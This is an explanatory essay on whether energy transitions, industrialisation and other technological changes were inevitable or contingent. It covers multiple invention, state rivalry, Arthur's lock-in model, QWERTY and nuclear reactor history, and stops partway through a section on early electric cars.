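# Technological determinism and contingency in energy and population transitions, and what they imply for forecasting

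## What do determinism and contingency claim?

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops along a largely fixed course and shapes society more than society shapes it. Historians, economists and sociologists have argued over it since the nineteenth century, mostly about a few very large changes: the adoption of farming, the switch from wood to coal, the start of sustained industrial growth, and the fall in birth rates. Determinists hold that such changes were bound to happen once certain conditions were in place. Their opponents stress contingency, the dependence of an outcome on events or choices that could easily have gone otherwise. The debate matters for forecasting because, in principle, someone could have predicted a change that had to happen.

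### The four changes

People in south-west Asia began to farm roughly 11,000 years ago. People in China, New Guinea, Mexico and the Andes later took up farming independently, with different crops. For most of the time since, nearly everyone lived in what the historian E. A. Wrigley called an organic economy, where food, fuel and materials come almost wholly from plants and animals. Such economies also tended to be Malthusian (after the economist Thomas Malthus), meaning that population growth absorbed any gain in output and living standards returned to their old level.

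England began to leave the organic economy when it turned to coal. This was an energy transition, a change in a society's main energy source. The American historian John Nef, whose work Turnbull (2021) describes in *Energy, history, and the humanities*, estimated that British coal output rose from 200,000 tons a year in 1560 to 3 million tons in 1710. Historians usually date sustained industrial growth later. Arnold Toynbee, who brought the phrase "Industrial Revolution" to English-speaking readers in 1881, dated the start of that revolution to 1760. Nef found that saltworks, glassmakers and shipyards were using coal to expand well before 1700, and he thought Toynbee's idea of a clean break was "essentially false". Both men accepted that industry had transformed Britain, but they disagreed about when.

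Birth rates fell last, starting in France in the late eighteenth century, in most of western Europe around the 1870s, and in much of Asia and Latin America after 1960. Demographers call the change from high death and birth rates to low ones the demographic transition, and deaths usually fall first. They track the fall in births with the total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have if she lived through her childbearing years and had children at today's rate for each age.

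Forecasters of ecological disaster apply the same style of reasoning to the future. They expect that using resources faster than nature can renew them (overshoot) will end in collapse, a large and lasting fall in population, output or political organisation within a few generations.

### From the hand-mill to soft determinism

Karl Marx wrote in *The Poverty of Philosophy* (1847) that the hand-mill "gives you society with the feudal lord" and that the steam-mill brings the industrial capitalist. The modern debate starts from this line, and scholars dispute how literally he meant it. Peter Stillman, in *Marx Myths and Legends*, treats the idea that Marx was an economic determinist as a myth, though he notes that readers have found everything from hard to soft determinism in Marx's 1859 Preface alone.

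The American economist Robert Heilbroner took the line literally in *Do Machines Make History?* (1967). He asked whether technology itself develops in a fixed order and whether a given technology imposes a given kind of society, since both would have to be true for the line to hold.

Heilbroner argued that technologies develop in a fixed order. A society must pass through the hand-mill to reach the steam-mill, and through electricity to reach nuclear power. As evidence he pointed to multiple invention, in which people independently invent the same thing. He also argued that technology rarely leaps (nobody experimented with electricity in 1500) and that scientists can make fair general predictions of technical capability 25 or even 50 years ahead. He attributed the order to two constraints, what people in a given age know and what their workshops can make. Hero of Alexandria depicted a steam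 device in antiquity, but a useful steam engine needed large iron cylinders of tolerable accuracy, and Watt and Boulton still had trouble fitting piston to cylinder in the eighteenth century.

Heilbroner admitted that this made his thesis plausible but did not prove it. The thesis is also narrower than it looks. "No steam-mill without the hand-mill" means that the hand-mill must come first, but it doesn't imply that a society with hand-mills will ever build anything else. He also limited the claim to societies interested in developing such technology.

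He was more guarded about technology's effect on society. Steam-powered factories did require workers who came to one site and kept the machinery's hours, and managers to coordinate them. But the Soviet Union had much the same technical base as the capitalist countries under a different political order. Marx, he remarked, would have been closer to the truth had he written of the industrial manager rather than the industrial capitalist. He also acknowledged that society shapes technology. Interchangeable parts failed in France and England, where government interest and market demand were lacking, and succeeded in America, where labour was expensive and the state gave support. He settled on "soft determinism", a phrase he took from William James, and thought technological determinism was mainly a problem of an age in which markets spread new machines quickly and governments had few means of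 steering them.

Merritt Roe Smith and Leo Marx's *Does Technology Drive History?* (1994) reprinted the essay as one of thirteen on the subject. The editors also distinguished hard from soft determinism. As the course blog *Technological Determinism (MSTU 4020; Week 2)* summarizes it, the hard version places the power to bring about change in technology itself, while the soft version places technology within a social, economic, political and cultural matrix. The trouble with the soft version is that it rules out so little that hardly any historian would reject it. One contributor, Bruce Bimber, wanted a stricter definition. According to The Frailest Thing's review, *Does Technology Drive History?*, he argued that only law-like links between technological causes and social effects should count as determinism, and that a theory of history built on such laws would be implausible.

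### Energy as the driver

Energy determinism is the view that the kind and amount of energy a society uses determine its main features. Turnbull traces its first wave to a mixture of thermodynamics and evolutionary theory. In the 1860s the philosopher Herbert Spencer pictured society as an organism that evolves by using energy more efficiently. Around 1900 the chemist Wilhelm Ostwald proposed a general thermodynamics of society, with energy as the ultimate source of social order. In about 1910 the American historian Henry Adams made the idea more pessimistic by basing a theory of historical change on entropy. Entropy is roughly the share of energy that can no longer do work, and it always increases in the universe as a whole.

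The sociologist Max Weber wrote an acerbic review of Ostwald, which Turnbull considers a necessary corrective. Historians judged Adams's physics out of date, and some suspected that he was joking at Ostwald's expense. For decades afterwards the idea lived mostly outside history departments. Its neatest statement came in the 1940s from the American anthropologist Leslie White, as a formula:

C = E × T

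Here C is the degree of cultural development, E the energy used per person per year, and T the efficiency of the tools that use it. If E doubles while T stays fixed, C doubles. But nobody has a unit for C, so nobody can check the equation quantitatively. It can only be read as a claim about direction, that more energy or better tools bring a more developed culture. The Soviet case is awkward for any stronger reading, although Heilbroner also thought that similar technologies were giving Russia and America similar social ailments.

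Historians of coal have mostly made weaker claims. Toynbee thought Britain grew by means of its coal and iron, but that the cause was an idea, the acceptance of competition in place of medieval regulation. In 1926 John Clapham treated cheap coal as a precondition. Nef held that without coal the expansion of industry "would have begun, but it could hardly have continued". Turnbull wants historians to avoid determinism, but he thinks ignoring energy would now be the worse mistake, given the roughly 1,800 billion tons of carbon dioxide released since Watt's engine.

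### The case for contingency

Sociologists strongly criticized the idea that technologies develop in a fixed sequence. In *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (1984), Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker borrowed a rule from the sociology of science, that researchers should explain accepted and rejected beliefs in the same way. Applied to machines, the rule means that researchers can't explain a design's success by the design alone. In Pinch and Bijker's model, technology develops along many branches as inventors produce variants and social groups select among them.

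Pinch and Bijker use the bicycle as their example. In the 1880s, manufacturers sold several safer versions of the high-wheeled penny-farthing, such as the Facile of 1879, while Lawson's Bicyclette failed commercially. A history traced backwards from the modern bicycle leaves out those safer versions as curiosities and runs in a nearly straight line through the penny-farthing and the Bicyclette. Different groups also saw different problems in the same object. Some villagers hated bicycles enough to throw stones and push sticks into the wheels. In 1885 a magazine assured a young lady that riding one was "not in itself sinful". Pinch and Bijker argue that a problem exists only where some group experiences it as a problem, so which groups are considered affects which design is chosen.

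The air-filled tyre shows how such a contest ends. According to UMSL's *The Social Construction*, a set of university course notes, Dunlop offered the tyre as a cure for vibration, but vibration did not trouble sporting cyclists, and many people found the tyre ugly and impractical. It won because it was fast, and after 1898 riders took the air tyre and the diamond frame for granted.

This is good evidence about form, from one product. It does not show that people might have gone without cheap personal transport altogether.

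The economic historian Joel Mokyr, in *King Kong and Cold Fusion* (2001), gives contingency a more exact sense by treating an economy as a system that settles into a steady state. If only one stable state exists, accidents delay the economy's arrival there but don't change the outcome. If there are several, a small shock may decide which one it reaches. An economy with several stable states can also show path dependence, in which early events affect later outcomes even after their original causes have gone, and lock-in, in which a technology stays dominant because so much has been built around it.

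To judge whether determinism or contingency fits a case, historians use a counterfactual, a reasoned account of what would have happened had one condition been different. In *The Value of Counterfactual Analysis* (2014), Lee Vinsel explains that we can test whether A caused B by considering a world without A. If B still happens there, A was not the cause. Vinsel adds that "contingent" is an incomplete word, and that the useful question is "contingent upon what?"

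### Why scale changes the answer

The political scientist Allan Dafoe wrote a doctoral thesis on this dispute in the early 2010s, when, he recalls, scholars in the field dismissed determinism as a straw man. In a February 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he separated several ideas that are called determinism. Technological politics is people building their aims into things, as when the planners of Paris laid out straight boulevards that helped cavalry reach riots. Technological momentum is the inertia of a system in which people have invested heavily, such as American cities built around the car. A third idea is that unintended consequences can move a society in a direction nobody chose. The boldest claims are about long trends, in energy use or the speed of transport, that seem to continue whatever particular people want.

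Dafoe's main point is about method. Scholars who study workshops and meetings tend to find choice and accident; scholars who study centuries and continents tend to find pattern. He compares the second group to someone who notices that high water follows the Moon, at a time when everyone else studies wind and thrown stones. The others may fairly ask for a mechanism, but the lack of one does not make the pattern unreal. (His own candidate is military and economic competition, which punishes societies that decline a useful technology.)

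The tide analogy is fair but limited, because anyone can check the Moon's effect against hundreds of tides, whereas Britain industrialised only once. Viewing history from a distance can also create a false pattern, as it did when the bicycle's development appeared to follow a straight line. A large-scale view does not always support determinism either. Mokyr grants that someone else would have made Edison's lightbulb, but thinks that other cultures basically would not have made one if the West had never discovered electricity.

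Vinsel gives a smaller example, the Eads Bridge at St. Louis, which beat a rival design largely because of James Eads's character. A historian of the bridge therefore finds contingency everywhere, while a historian of railways sees one more link in the network. Both can be right because they are explaining different things.

### Whether, when, where and in what form

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing four claims. A determinist may hold that a change was bound to happen at all, to happen at about a certain time, to happen in a certain place, or to take a certain form. Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others. The bicycle example concerns form, Nef's argument with Toynbee concerns timing, and the question of why England burned coal before its neighbours did concerns place.

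A little arithmetic shows how far the claims can come apart. Suppose a change has a 20% chance of arriving in any given century, and that this chance never varies. The chance that it has still not arrived after n centuries is 0.8 multiplied by itself n times, so the chance that it has arrived is 1 − 0.8ⁿ. That gives 67% within five centuries and 89% within ten. Other rates give these figures:

| Chance per century | Within one century | Within five | Within ten |
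|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 23% | 40% |
| 20% | 20% | 67% | 89% |
| 50% | 50% | 97% | 99.9% |

At 20% per century, the change is almost certain to come eventually, and the chance that it takes more than fifty centuries is about one in 70,000. But its date is accidental. It has a one-in-ten chance of coming within the first fifty years and the same chance of taking more than a thousand. Historians will therefore call the same change inevitable or a matter of luck depending on whether they count in millennia or decades.

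Similar reasoning applies to where the change happens. If five regions each have an independent 20% chance of making the change in a given century, there is a 67% chance that at least one does, though nobody could say beforehand which. If one region has a 20% chance per century and its only rival has a 5% chance, the favoured region comes first about four times in five. Its advantage is then a real cause, even though the rival sometimes comes first.

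The calculation assumes that the chance stays constant, but real chances change. If knowledge accumulates and raises the rate, the likely dates bunch together and even the timing becomes partly predictable. If the opportunity can close, the change is no longer certain to happen. Suppose that after every century without the change there is a 10% risk that the conditions for it vanish for good. The chance that it ever happens is then 0.2 ÷ (1 − 0.8 × 0.9), or about 71%. A determinist about any of the four changes therefore has to show that the conditions for it existed and that they lasted or kept coming back.

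## What could make an invention hard to avoid?

Determinists have proposed two mechanisms that could make an invention hard to avoid. The first, convergence, affects whether anyone makes the invention. If many people are trying to solve a problem and only a few techniques solve it well, separate searchers will tend to find the same one. The second, competition, affects whether societies adopt it, because states that decline a useful technique are at a disadvantage against their rivals.

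### Counting the second inventors

The main evidence for convergence is multiple invention, in which several people independently invent the same thing. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 cases from science and technology. One was the electric railway, which at least six men claimed to have invented. Ogburn and Thomas suggested that it was inevitable once railways and electric motors existed. The sociologist Robert Merton had collected 261 cases by 1961. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, he argued that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are working on the problem.

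Merton thought that the discoveries that needed explaining were those made by only one person. He suspected that rivals would have made most of them too if they had not stopped work when they heard the news. In *Convergence*, a chapter of *What Technology Wants*, the writer Kevin Kelly gives an example from 1949, when the mathematician Jacques Hadamard dropped a set of questions because he saw other authors following the same line.

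A list of multiples cannot show how common they are, because it leaves out everything that only one person invented. It is also unclear how similar two inventions must be to count as the same one. Michaël Bikard, who studies simultaneous discoveries, writes in INSEAD Knowledge that critics attacked the 1922 list for being imprecise about this.

The psychologist Dean Simonton pooled several such lists into 1,546 cases and found that the number of discoverers per case followed a Poisson distribution. This is the pattern that appears when many people each have a small, independent chance of producing a rare event. Kelly takes it as a sign that individual discoverers are interchangeable. But the same formula also gives the share of possible discoveries that nobody makes. If each one has μ discoverers on average, the chance that it has exactly k is

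e^(−μ) × μ^k ÷ k!

If possible discoveries have an average of one finder each (μ = 1), 37% have no finder, 37% have one, and 26% have two or more. With μ = 4, fewer than 2% go unfound. So the case for inevitability depends on how large μ is, and estimating μ requires counting inventions with a single inventor as well as those with several.

The economist Matt Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, reviewed several attempts at such a count. The sociologist Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 academics in 1966 and found that 63% had been beaten to a result at least once in their careers, but only 1.2% had already been beaten on their current project. Clancy assumes that the typical project was half finished, so he doubles the second figure to about 2.5% per project. A scientist who runs that risk on each of forty projects has a 64% chance of being beaten at least once, so the two findings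 are compatible. Kelly treats scientists' reports of being beaten as the strongest evidence that simultaneous invention is everywhere, but they are equally consistent with a low rate per project.

Brian Potter, who writes about the history of technology, made a separate count of important inventions in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025). The last row of this table shows his result, below those that Clancy reviewed or estimated.

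| What the researchers counted | Share with more than one finder |
|---|---|
| Academics' research projects, 1966 | about 2.5% |
| Protein structures, 1999–2017 | 2.9% |
| New technical terms in evolutionary medicine, 2007–2011 | at most 5.6% |
| US patent applications, 1996–2012 | 0.02% |
| US patents that someone reinvented within a decade | at most 8% |
| Historic inventions, 1800–1970 | 38% |

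The 8% figure is an upper bound, because patent examiners cited about 14% of patents as grounds for rejecting at least one later application, and Clancy estimates that at most 57% of those rejections were permanent.

Potter examined the roughly 190 inventions dated from 1800 to 1970 in Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions. For 72 of them he found more than one success or near-success. Adding serious failed attempts and workable descriptions brought the total to 105, or 55%. The physicist Julius Lilienfeld, for example, patented an idea for a transistor in 1926 that he almost certainly could not have built. Potter tried to leave out copies, such as the vulcanized rubber Thomas Hancock developed after examining a sample of Charles Goodyear's. He acknowledges that many of these decisions were judgement calls. He found no clear change in the overall rate across the period, whereas Kelly,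 following Simonton, reports that simultaneous discovery has become more common over the centuries. In *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, the legal scholar Mark Lemley writes that almost every significant technology was invented by two or more teams at nearly the same time, a stronger claim than Potter's figures support.

The most likely reason for the gap between 2.5% and 38% is that important problems attract more people. In structural biology, where researchers deposit their results in a common database, the busiest group of proteins drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Clancy calculates that if the chance of someone else publishing an idea is 2–3% a year, there is a 54–67% chance that nobody does so within twenty years. At 10% a year, that falls to 12%. He concludes that the core of technical knowledge is robust, but the more minor ideas that build on it are not.

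But twenty years is short in the history of farming or coal. At a steady 2.5% a year, the chance that someone has the idea within a century is 92%. Clancy worries most about ideas whose importance becomes clear only afterwards, since few people will have been looking for them. Potter's high rate is some reassurance, because his list includes inventions of this kind, such as electrical induction, though the list can't include important inventions that nobody ever made.

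### What the inventors already shared

Mokyr objects that those who cite lists of multiples are asking the wrong question. The people who might have replaced the inventor already shared the knowledge that the invention needed, as with Edison's lightbulb. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both reached the theory of natural selection after reading the same book by Thomas Malthus.

Mokyr divides the problem into three questions: whether people come to understand the relevant part of nature, whether anyone turns that understanding into a technique, and whether the society then selects the technique over its alternatives. If the chance of gaining the knowledge is 30%, and the chances of invention and then of selection are each 90%, the chance of the whole sequence is 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 24%, even though two of the three steps are very likely. People sometimes find a technique by accident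 without knowing why it works, but Mokyr argues that they soon run out of ways to improve it.

Merton and Kelly can accept much of this, since both claimed only that inventions become inevitable once the supporting knowledge and tools exist. The remaining dispute is whether separate groups of people would arrive at the same knowledge.

During the Second World War, six teams working in secrecy, three in the United States and one each in France, Germany and the Soviet Union, independently found the four-factor formula, which engineers use to calculate the critical mass for a nuclear chain reaction. The physicist Spencer Weart compared their work, and Kelly reports that the teams wrote the formula in different ways and that four of them mostly ignored it as mere theory. Kelly concludes that the formula was inevitable but the particular way it was written was not. This is only a partial test,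 because secrecy had separated the teams for just a few years, and before the war they had all learned from the same published physics.

Longer separations led to more divergence. During the First World War, citations to papers from enemy countries fell by 85%, and Clancy reports that the titles of papers on the two sides grew less alike each year until the war ended. During the Cold War, Soviet mathematicians built up fields in which Americans did little work. In 1990, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis found that Soviet researchers had worked extensively on a kind of problem that had stumped him for 20 years. Yet the arrival of Soviet work and mathematicians barely changed the total number of American papers or the citations to them. Clancy suggests that the most important ideas may have crossed the Iron Curtain earlier, or that both sides may have found them independently.

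A better test would use societies that had no contact. In *Progression of the Inevitable* (2009), Kelly argues that the ancient timelines of separate continents converge on a set order of inventions. A close match is unlikely to be chance. Five inventions can appear in 120 different orders (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1), so two isolated societies would agree on all five by luck less than 1% of the time. But the match may only mean that later inventions need earlier ones, as Heilbroner's steam-mill needed the hand-mill. We also can't tell from it how many societies stopped partway.

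The founders of the startup Mechanize make a similar case in *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025), comparing the Aztecs with the Spanish, who met in 1519 after their populations had developed separately for more than 10,000 years. Both had irrigation, terraced fields, currency, monumental stone buildings and street grids around public squares. Both used zero, though Spain had borrowed it from India by way of Arab mathematicians. These similarities are evidence of convergence, as are the independent origins of farming, but they were picked out because they are similarities. Unlike Spain, the Aztecs had no ocean-going fleets. The same technique can also have different effects in different places. Chinese printers had movable type centuries before Gutenberg, but it was much less useful to them because they needed thousands of characters.

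Matthijs Maas, in *No True Scotland*, points out that comparisons of this kind can become circular. If a society counts as a civilization only when it has certain technologies, then all civilizations will have converged on them by definition. His counterexamples include Cahokia, a large pre-Columbian settlement in North America, whose people built a complex hierarchical society without writing.

Clancy, in *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, takes a position between Mokyr and Kelly. He thinks accidents give some technologies an early lead that then reinforces itself, so history strongly influences timing, sequence and details. But he also thinks people can probably discover nature's basic regularities by many routes, so the major kinds of technology will tend to appear eventually. Evidence from isolated societies supports this view for farming and building, which people can improve by trial and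 error. Nobody can run the same check on electricity or antibiotics, because a single connected scientific tradition reached them first and then spread across the world.

### Rivalry between states

A society may fail to adopt a technique even when it works. New techniques hurt people who have invested in the old ones, and those people lobby against the change. The economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn estimate that lobbies account for half of the observed variation in how technologies spread.

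Determinists reply that a society that gives in to such resistance suffers for it. In Dafoe's argument the harm comes from military and economic rivalry, and the political scientist Kenneth Waltz similarly wrote of the "evolutionary pressure" on states that have no government above them. Rivals may conquer or impoverish a society that holds back, or its rulers may see the danger coming and adopt the technique in time. Joseph Stalin appealed to that danger in 1931, when he said that the Soviet Union was 50 or 100 years behind and had to catch up in ten or "go under".

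Helen Milner and Sondre Solstad tested whether rulers respond in this way in *Technological Change and the International System*. In their model, a government chooses how much to support a new technology, from blocking it to backing it fully. Firms reward the government for holding back, and consumers reward it for going ahead. The country may then get into a dispute with a foreign state, whose strength could fall anywhere within a set range. Supporting the technology makes the country stronger. If the two sides are closely matched, neither backs down and the stronger is more likely to win. If one is much stronger, the weaker one backs down.

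When γ is large, most disputes are lopsided, and a little extra strength rarely changes the result. When states are more equal, it often does. In equilibrium the government chooses the s that maximizes

3V(s; τ) + g_f(s) + g_c(s)

V is the expected payoff from disputes, τ = p ÷ γ measures how competitive the world is, and g_f and g_c are what firms and consumers gain or lose from the technology itself. V counts three times because the government, firms and consumers all suffer if the country loses. Extra support for the technology adds more to V when τ is high, so the model predicts faster adoption in a more competitive world.

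Milner and Solstad checked this against the spread of twenty technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, in nearly 160 countries between 1820 and 2008. They measured the yearly growth in units per person, such as kilometres of railway. For competition they used a standard index of how concentrated power is among states:

√[(Σπᵢ² − 1/n) ÷ (1 − 1/n)]

In this formula, n is the number of states and πᵢ is state i's share of world power, measured as the average of its shares of total population, urban population, military spending, soldiers, iron and steel output, and energy use. The index is 0 if all states have equal power and 1 if one state has all of it.

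They found that adoption was faster when power was less concentrated. A fall of one standard deviation in the index, from 0.28 to 0.24, was associated with a rise in the adoption rate from 4.26% to 5.6% a year. In yearly world averages, concentration alone accounted for about 40% of the variation in the adoption rate. Past changes in concentration helped predict adoption, but past adoption did not help predict concentration. Excluding televisions and cash machines, which are little use against a foreign rival, made the relationship about 20% stronger, as the theory predicts.

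The 82,567 observations in the main analysis overstate the strength of this evidence. Every country has the same concentration score in a given year, so there are only about 190 separate values, and those for neighbouring years are similar. The index also jumps after large wars, and wars could slow adoption for other reasons. Milner and Solstad still found the relationship after allowing for the Cold War and the five years after each world war, but they accept that causes are difficult to untangle over so long a period. Their result is also about how quickly countries adopt technologies. It does not show that rivalry eliminates societies that hold back, and they found no link between concentration and when people invented the twenty technologies.

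### How Sweden came to build railways

Milner and Solstad also report that by 1853 members of the Swedish parliament had been rejecting proposals for state funding of railways for more than 25 years. Count Adolph Eugene von Rosen tried to raise private money in 1845 and again in 1847–48, but failed both times. The state had already lost money on the Göta Canal. Some opponents warned that railways would spread cholera, and large landowners feared the political effects of industry.

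The Crimean War began in October 1853, and Sweden's parliament met the following month. Johan August Gripenstedt, who later became finance minister, compared railways to fortifications and argued that the state had to be responsible for them. Members already took it for granted that trains were useful for moving troops, but defence had become more urgent. Parliament soon agreed to large public investments, and the state gave Nils Ericson, a navy colonel, sweeping powers over the main lines. Sweden built its first railways in the late 1850s, and they cut freight rates by more than half. By the early 1870s railway building took almost 15% of government revenue.

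Sweden might have built railways even without the Crimean War. The great powers fought four more wars in the next fifteen years, and any of them might have alarmed parliament in the same way. But the Crimean War helped to break up the order that had kept Europe at peace for forty years, so the later wars were not wholly independent of it. The case supports the determinist claim that Sweden would have got railways at some point in the nineteenth century, but not a claim to know the decade.

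Barnett and colleagues draw a broader rule from other failed refusals, such as Britain's early nineteenth-century ban on exporting industrial machinery, which smugglers evaded by taking the designs abroad. They argue that societies can give up a technology only if it has good substitutes, as nuclear power does, or if its advantages arrive slowly, as with human cloning, which would take decades to give a country any edge. Cloned children seemed imminent in March 1998, when a magazine cover that the technology writer Dave Karpf recalls in *The myth of technological inevitability* featured a fictional clone born in 1999. The rule is plausible, but people can explain away any counterexample unless someone says in advance which technologies give a decisive advantage.

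Maas also warns about survivorship bias. Historians know most about the societies that lasted, so they can overstate how much technology helped those societies survive. Some states with more elaborate technology fell to rivals without it, as when the Sea Peoples attacked the kingdoms of the eastern Mediterranean at the end of the Bronze Age.

Competition also can't correct an oversight that every society shares. The maser, the microwave forerunner of the laser, is an example. Its scientific and technical ingredients had existed for decades before the physicist Charles Townes combined them, according to the historian Joan Bromberg, whom Potter cites in a passage reproduced on the blog (Roughly) Daily. No country fell behind in those decades for lack of a maser, because no country had one.

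## How can small events settle which technology wins?

Several techniques can often do the same job, and rivalry between states may give people no reason to prefer one. In 1900, Americans could buy a petrol, a steam or an electric car. The result of such a contest affects what form a change takes, but not whether it happens. In a working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), the economist W. Brian Arthur showed how accidents can settle the result. He published the model as *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989).

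### Arthur's model

The model describes technologies with increasing returns to adoption, meaning that each becomes more valuable as more people use it, because makers learn from experience and users benefit from being compatible with one another. Other technologies have decreasing returns. Hydroelectric power, for example, becomes more expensive as it spreads because suitable dam sites become scarcer.

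Arthur starts with an island where cars all arrive at about the same time and drivers don't mind which side of the road they use. Once one side has a large enough lead among drivers, everyone else joins it, and something as minor as a dog running into the road may decide which side that is.

In the full model, buyers arrive one at a time, in random order. Each buys whichever of two technologies, A or B, is worth more to them at that moment, and keeps it. Half of the buyers lean towards A and half towards B. Suppose that a buyer values the favoured technology at 10 and the other at 8, and that each earlier adoption of a technology adds 1 to its value. If n_A and n_B are the numbers of people who have already adopted each one, the values are:

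| | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer who leans towards A | 10 + n_A | 8 + n_B |
| Buyer who leans towards B | 8 + n_A | 10 + n_B |

At first everyone follows their own taste. A buyer who leans towards B will choose A if 8 + n_A is greater than 10 + n_B, which happens when A leads by more than two adoptions. The same holds in reverse. So once A leads by three, both kinds of buyer choose A, every purchase widens its lead, and the market is locked in.

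The order in which buyers arrive decides which technology wins. Suppose three buyers lean towards A and three lean towards B. If one group comes first, all six buy the technology that group prefers. If buyers from the two groups alternate, each technology gets three sales and the contest stays open.

*Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an appendix to a simulation paper, explains that one technology's lead over another behaves like a gambler's winnings in a fair coin-tossing game that stops at plus or minus three. This assumes that an indifferent buyer follows their own taste. If technology A leads by x purchases, its chance of winning is (x + 3) ÷ 6, so the first buyer can raise that chance from one half to two thirds by choosing A. Lock-in takes nine purchases on average and has a 97% chance of happening by the twenty-fifth.

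If returns increase with adoption, an observer who knew all the adopters' tastes but not their order of arrival could predict that one technology would take the market, but not which one. Arthur calls the events that determine this order "small" because they lie outside the observer's knowledge. If returns are constant or diminishing, the order of arrival stops mattering over time and the market tends towards an even split.

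Merit still affects the odds. If 60% of buyers lean towards A and lock-in needs a lead of k, the chance that B wins is

1 ÷ (1 + 1.5ᵏ)

If a lead of three adoptions is enough for lock-in, technology B wins 23% of the time. If each adoption adds only 0.1 to a technology's value, lock-in requires a lead of 21, and B's chance falls to about one in 5,000. Small events matter most when the benefit from other people's adoption is large compared with the differences in taste.

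The winner may also be the worse technology. In another of Arthur's examples, the first adopter gets 10 from A and only 4 from B, but B improves faster and is worth more once over thirty people have adopted it. Every adopter chooses A, so B never gets its first user. A subsidy would have to close the whole gap between an established technology and an untried one, so a small subsidy would not help.

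### Was QWERTY a mistake?

Arthur's best-known example is the typewriter keyboard, which the economic historian Paul David made famous in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985). To stop the type bars of his machine from jamming, Christopher Sholes arranged the letters in 1873 so that, for most words, the bars came up from different directions. The Remington factory made about 1,000 machines. Employers bought them, typists learned the layout, and other manufacturers copied it. David argued that the industry had standardized too early on "the wrong system". He repeated a claim that typists who switched to August Dvorak's 1932 layout would recover the cost of retraining within ten days.

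Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior. Three ergonomics studies they cited put the rival Dvorak layout's advantage in average speed at 2.3%, 5% and 6.2%, whereas Arthur had reported 35%. *The Dvorak Keyboard*, a web page hosted by MIT, describes the US Navy trials that seemed to favour Dvorak as biased at best and fabricated at worst. Earle Strong's properly controlled study for the US government in the mid-1950s found no case for switching. Kay (2013), in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, goes further and argues that QWERTY and its French and German relatives were efficient solutions to the problems of their time.

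There is strong evidence that typists don't lose much by using QWERTY instead of Dvorak's layout. But QWERTY's survival is an example of path dependence whether or not Dvorak's layout is slightly faster, because QWERTY was shaped by the problem of jamming type bars, which modern keyboards don't have.

In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis distinguish three degrees of path dependence. It is first-degree if the early choice does no harm, as with which side a person parts their hair on. It is second-degree if the choice turns out badly but nobody could have known. It is third-degree if people could have recognised and achieved something better, either then or now. Liebowitz and Margolis argue that only third-degree path dependence is a market failure, and that it is very hard to demonstrate.

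Critics also think that Arthur's assumptions rule out the usual remedies for lock-in to a worse technology. In his model, buyers cannot wait and nobody owns either technology. In real markets, an owner can subsidize early buyers and recover the money from later ones, and the owner of the better technology can afford to spend more.

In the contest between two videotape formats, Sony's Betamax and JVC's VHS, an early lead did not lock in the market. Sony began selling Betamax in April 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. Its cassette was the size of a paperback and recorded for one hour, while JVC used a bigger cassette that held more tape. RCA launched a four-hour VHS machine in the summer of 1977, and VHS outsold Betamax within months. The two machines were otherwise very similar, so buyers got the feature they wanted most, which was longer recording.

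This is a good reply to the claim that markets often choose badly, but it matters less to a historian who asks whether things could have gone otherwise. If the two formats had been identical, the choice between them would have been harmless but entirely accidental. An owner's subsidy is also less likely to decide which technology wins when the technology depends on public works or state programmes, as energy technologies often do.

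### Reactors built for submarines

Most nuclear power stations use light-water reactors, in which ordinary water both slows the neutrons and carries away the heat. In 1990 the economist Robin Cowan used their history to test the theory of increasing returns. Light water dominated the market despite its reputation as an inferior design. Cowan attributed this to the US Navy, which had adopted light water early to drive submarines and had paid for heavy development. This gave light water a large head start when a market for civilian nuclear power appeared, and it was entrenched by the time other designs were ready to compete.

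Physics Today's *Why did the US abandon a lead in reactor design?*, an opinion article, recounts that the team of Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the navy's reactor programme, adapted a design meant for the aircraft carrier USS Enterprise to build the country's first nuclear power station, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania. The station was running less than four years after construction began, and commercial firms then extended the navy's design. A submarine needs a compact power source, whereas an electricity company mainly needs a cheap one, so a design that suited the navy did not necessarily suit electricity companies.

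Nobody can be sure that light-water reactors were the worse choice, because their rivals never received the same development. Liebowitz and Margolis describe Cowan's later model of this difficulty, in which nobody knows at the start which technology is better. Each trial improves the technology being tested and reduces uncertainty about its merits, so people may settle on one before they have learned enough about the others. Liebowitz and Margolis consider this error avoidable in principle, since a planner could pay for more trials.

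The navy's programme was a small event only in Arthur's special sense. It was a huge state project, driven by the Cold War rivalry that determinists regard as a steady pressure towards new technology. The accident was that this rivalry created a demand for submarines before anyone needed nuclear electricity. That timing influenced which reactor became standard, but Cowan's evidence gives no reason to think that nuclear power would not have appeared otherwise. Even the standard reactor was not used everywhere, since Canada developed a heavy-water reactor with state support and kept it.

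### Electric cars without electricity

Arthur thought petrol cars gained a decisive edge over steam between 1896 and 1898, when one or two petrol designs were temporarily better and large manufacturers such as Ransom Olds switched to them. He cited engineering studies suggesting that steam, with equal development, might have been preferable. But only 20% of the cars made in the United States in 1900 ran on petrol, and the rest were steam or electric, so any edge petrol had by then did not come from having more users.

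The economic historians Taalbi and Nielsen (2021) looked for another explanation in *The role of energy infrastructure in shaping early adoption*, using data they collected on more than 36,000 passenger car models made in the United States between 1895 and 1942. In their Scientific American summary, *The New Deal Came Too Late for Electric Vehicles*, they report that electric cars cost more than petrol cars, but not after adjusting for performance. The electric cars of the 1910s had an average range of about 90 miles.

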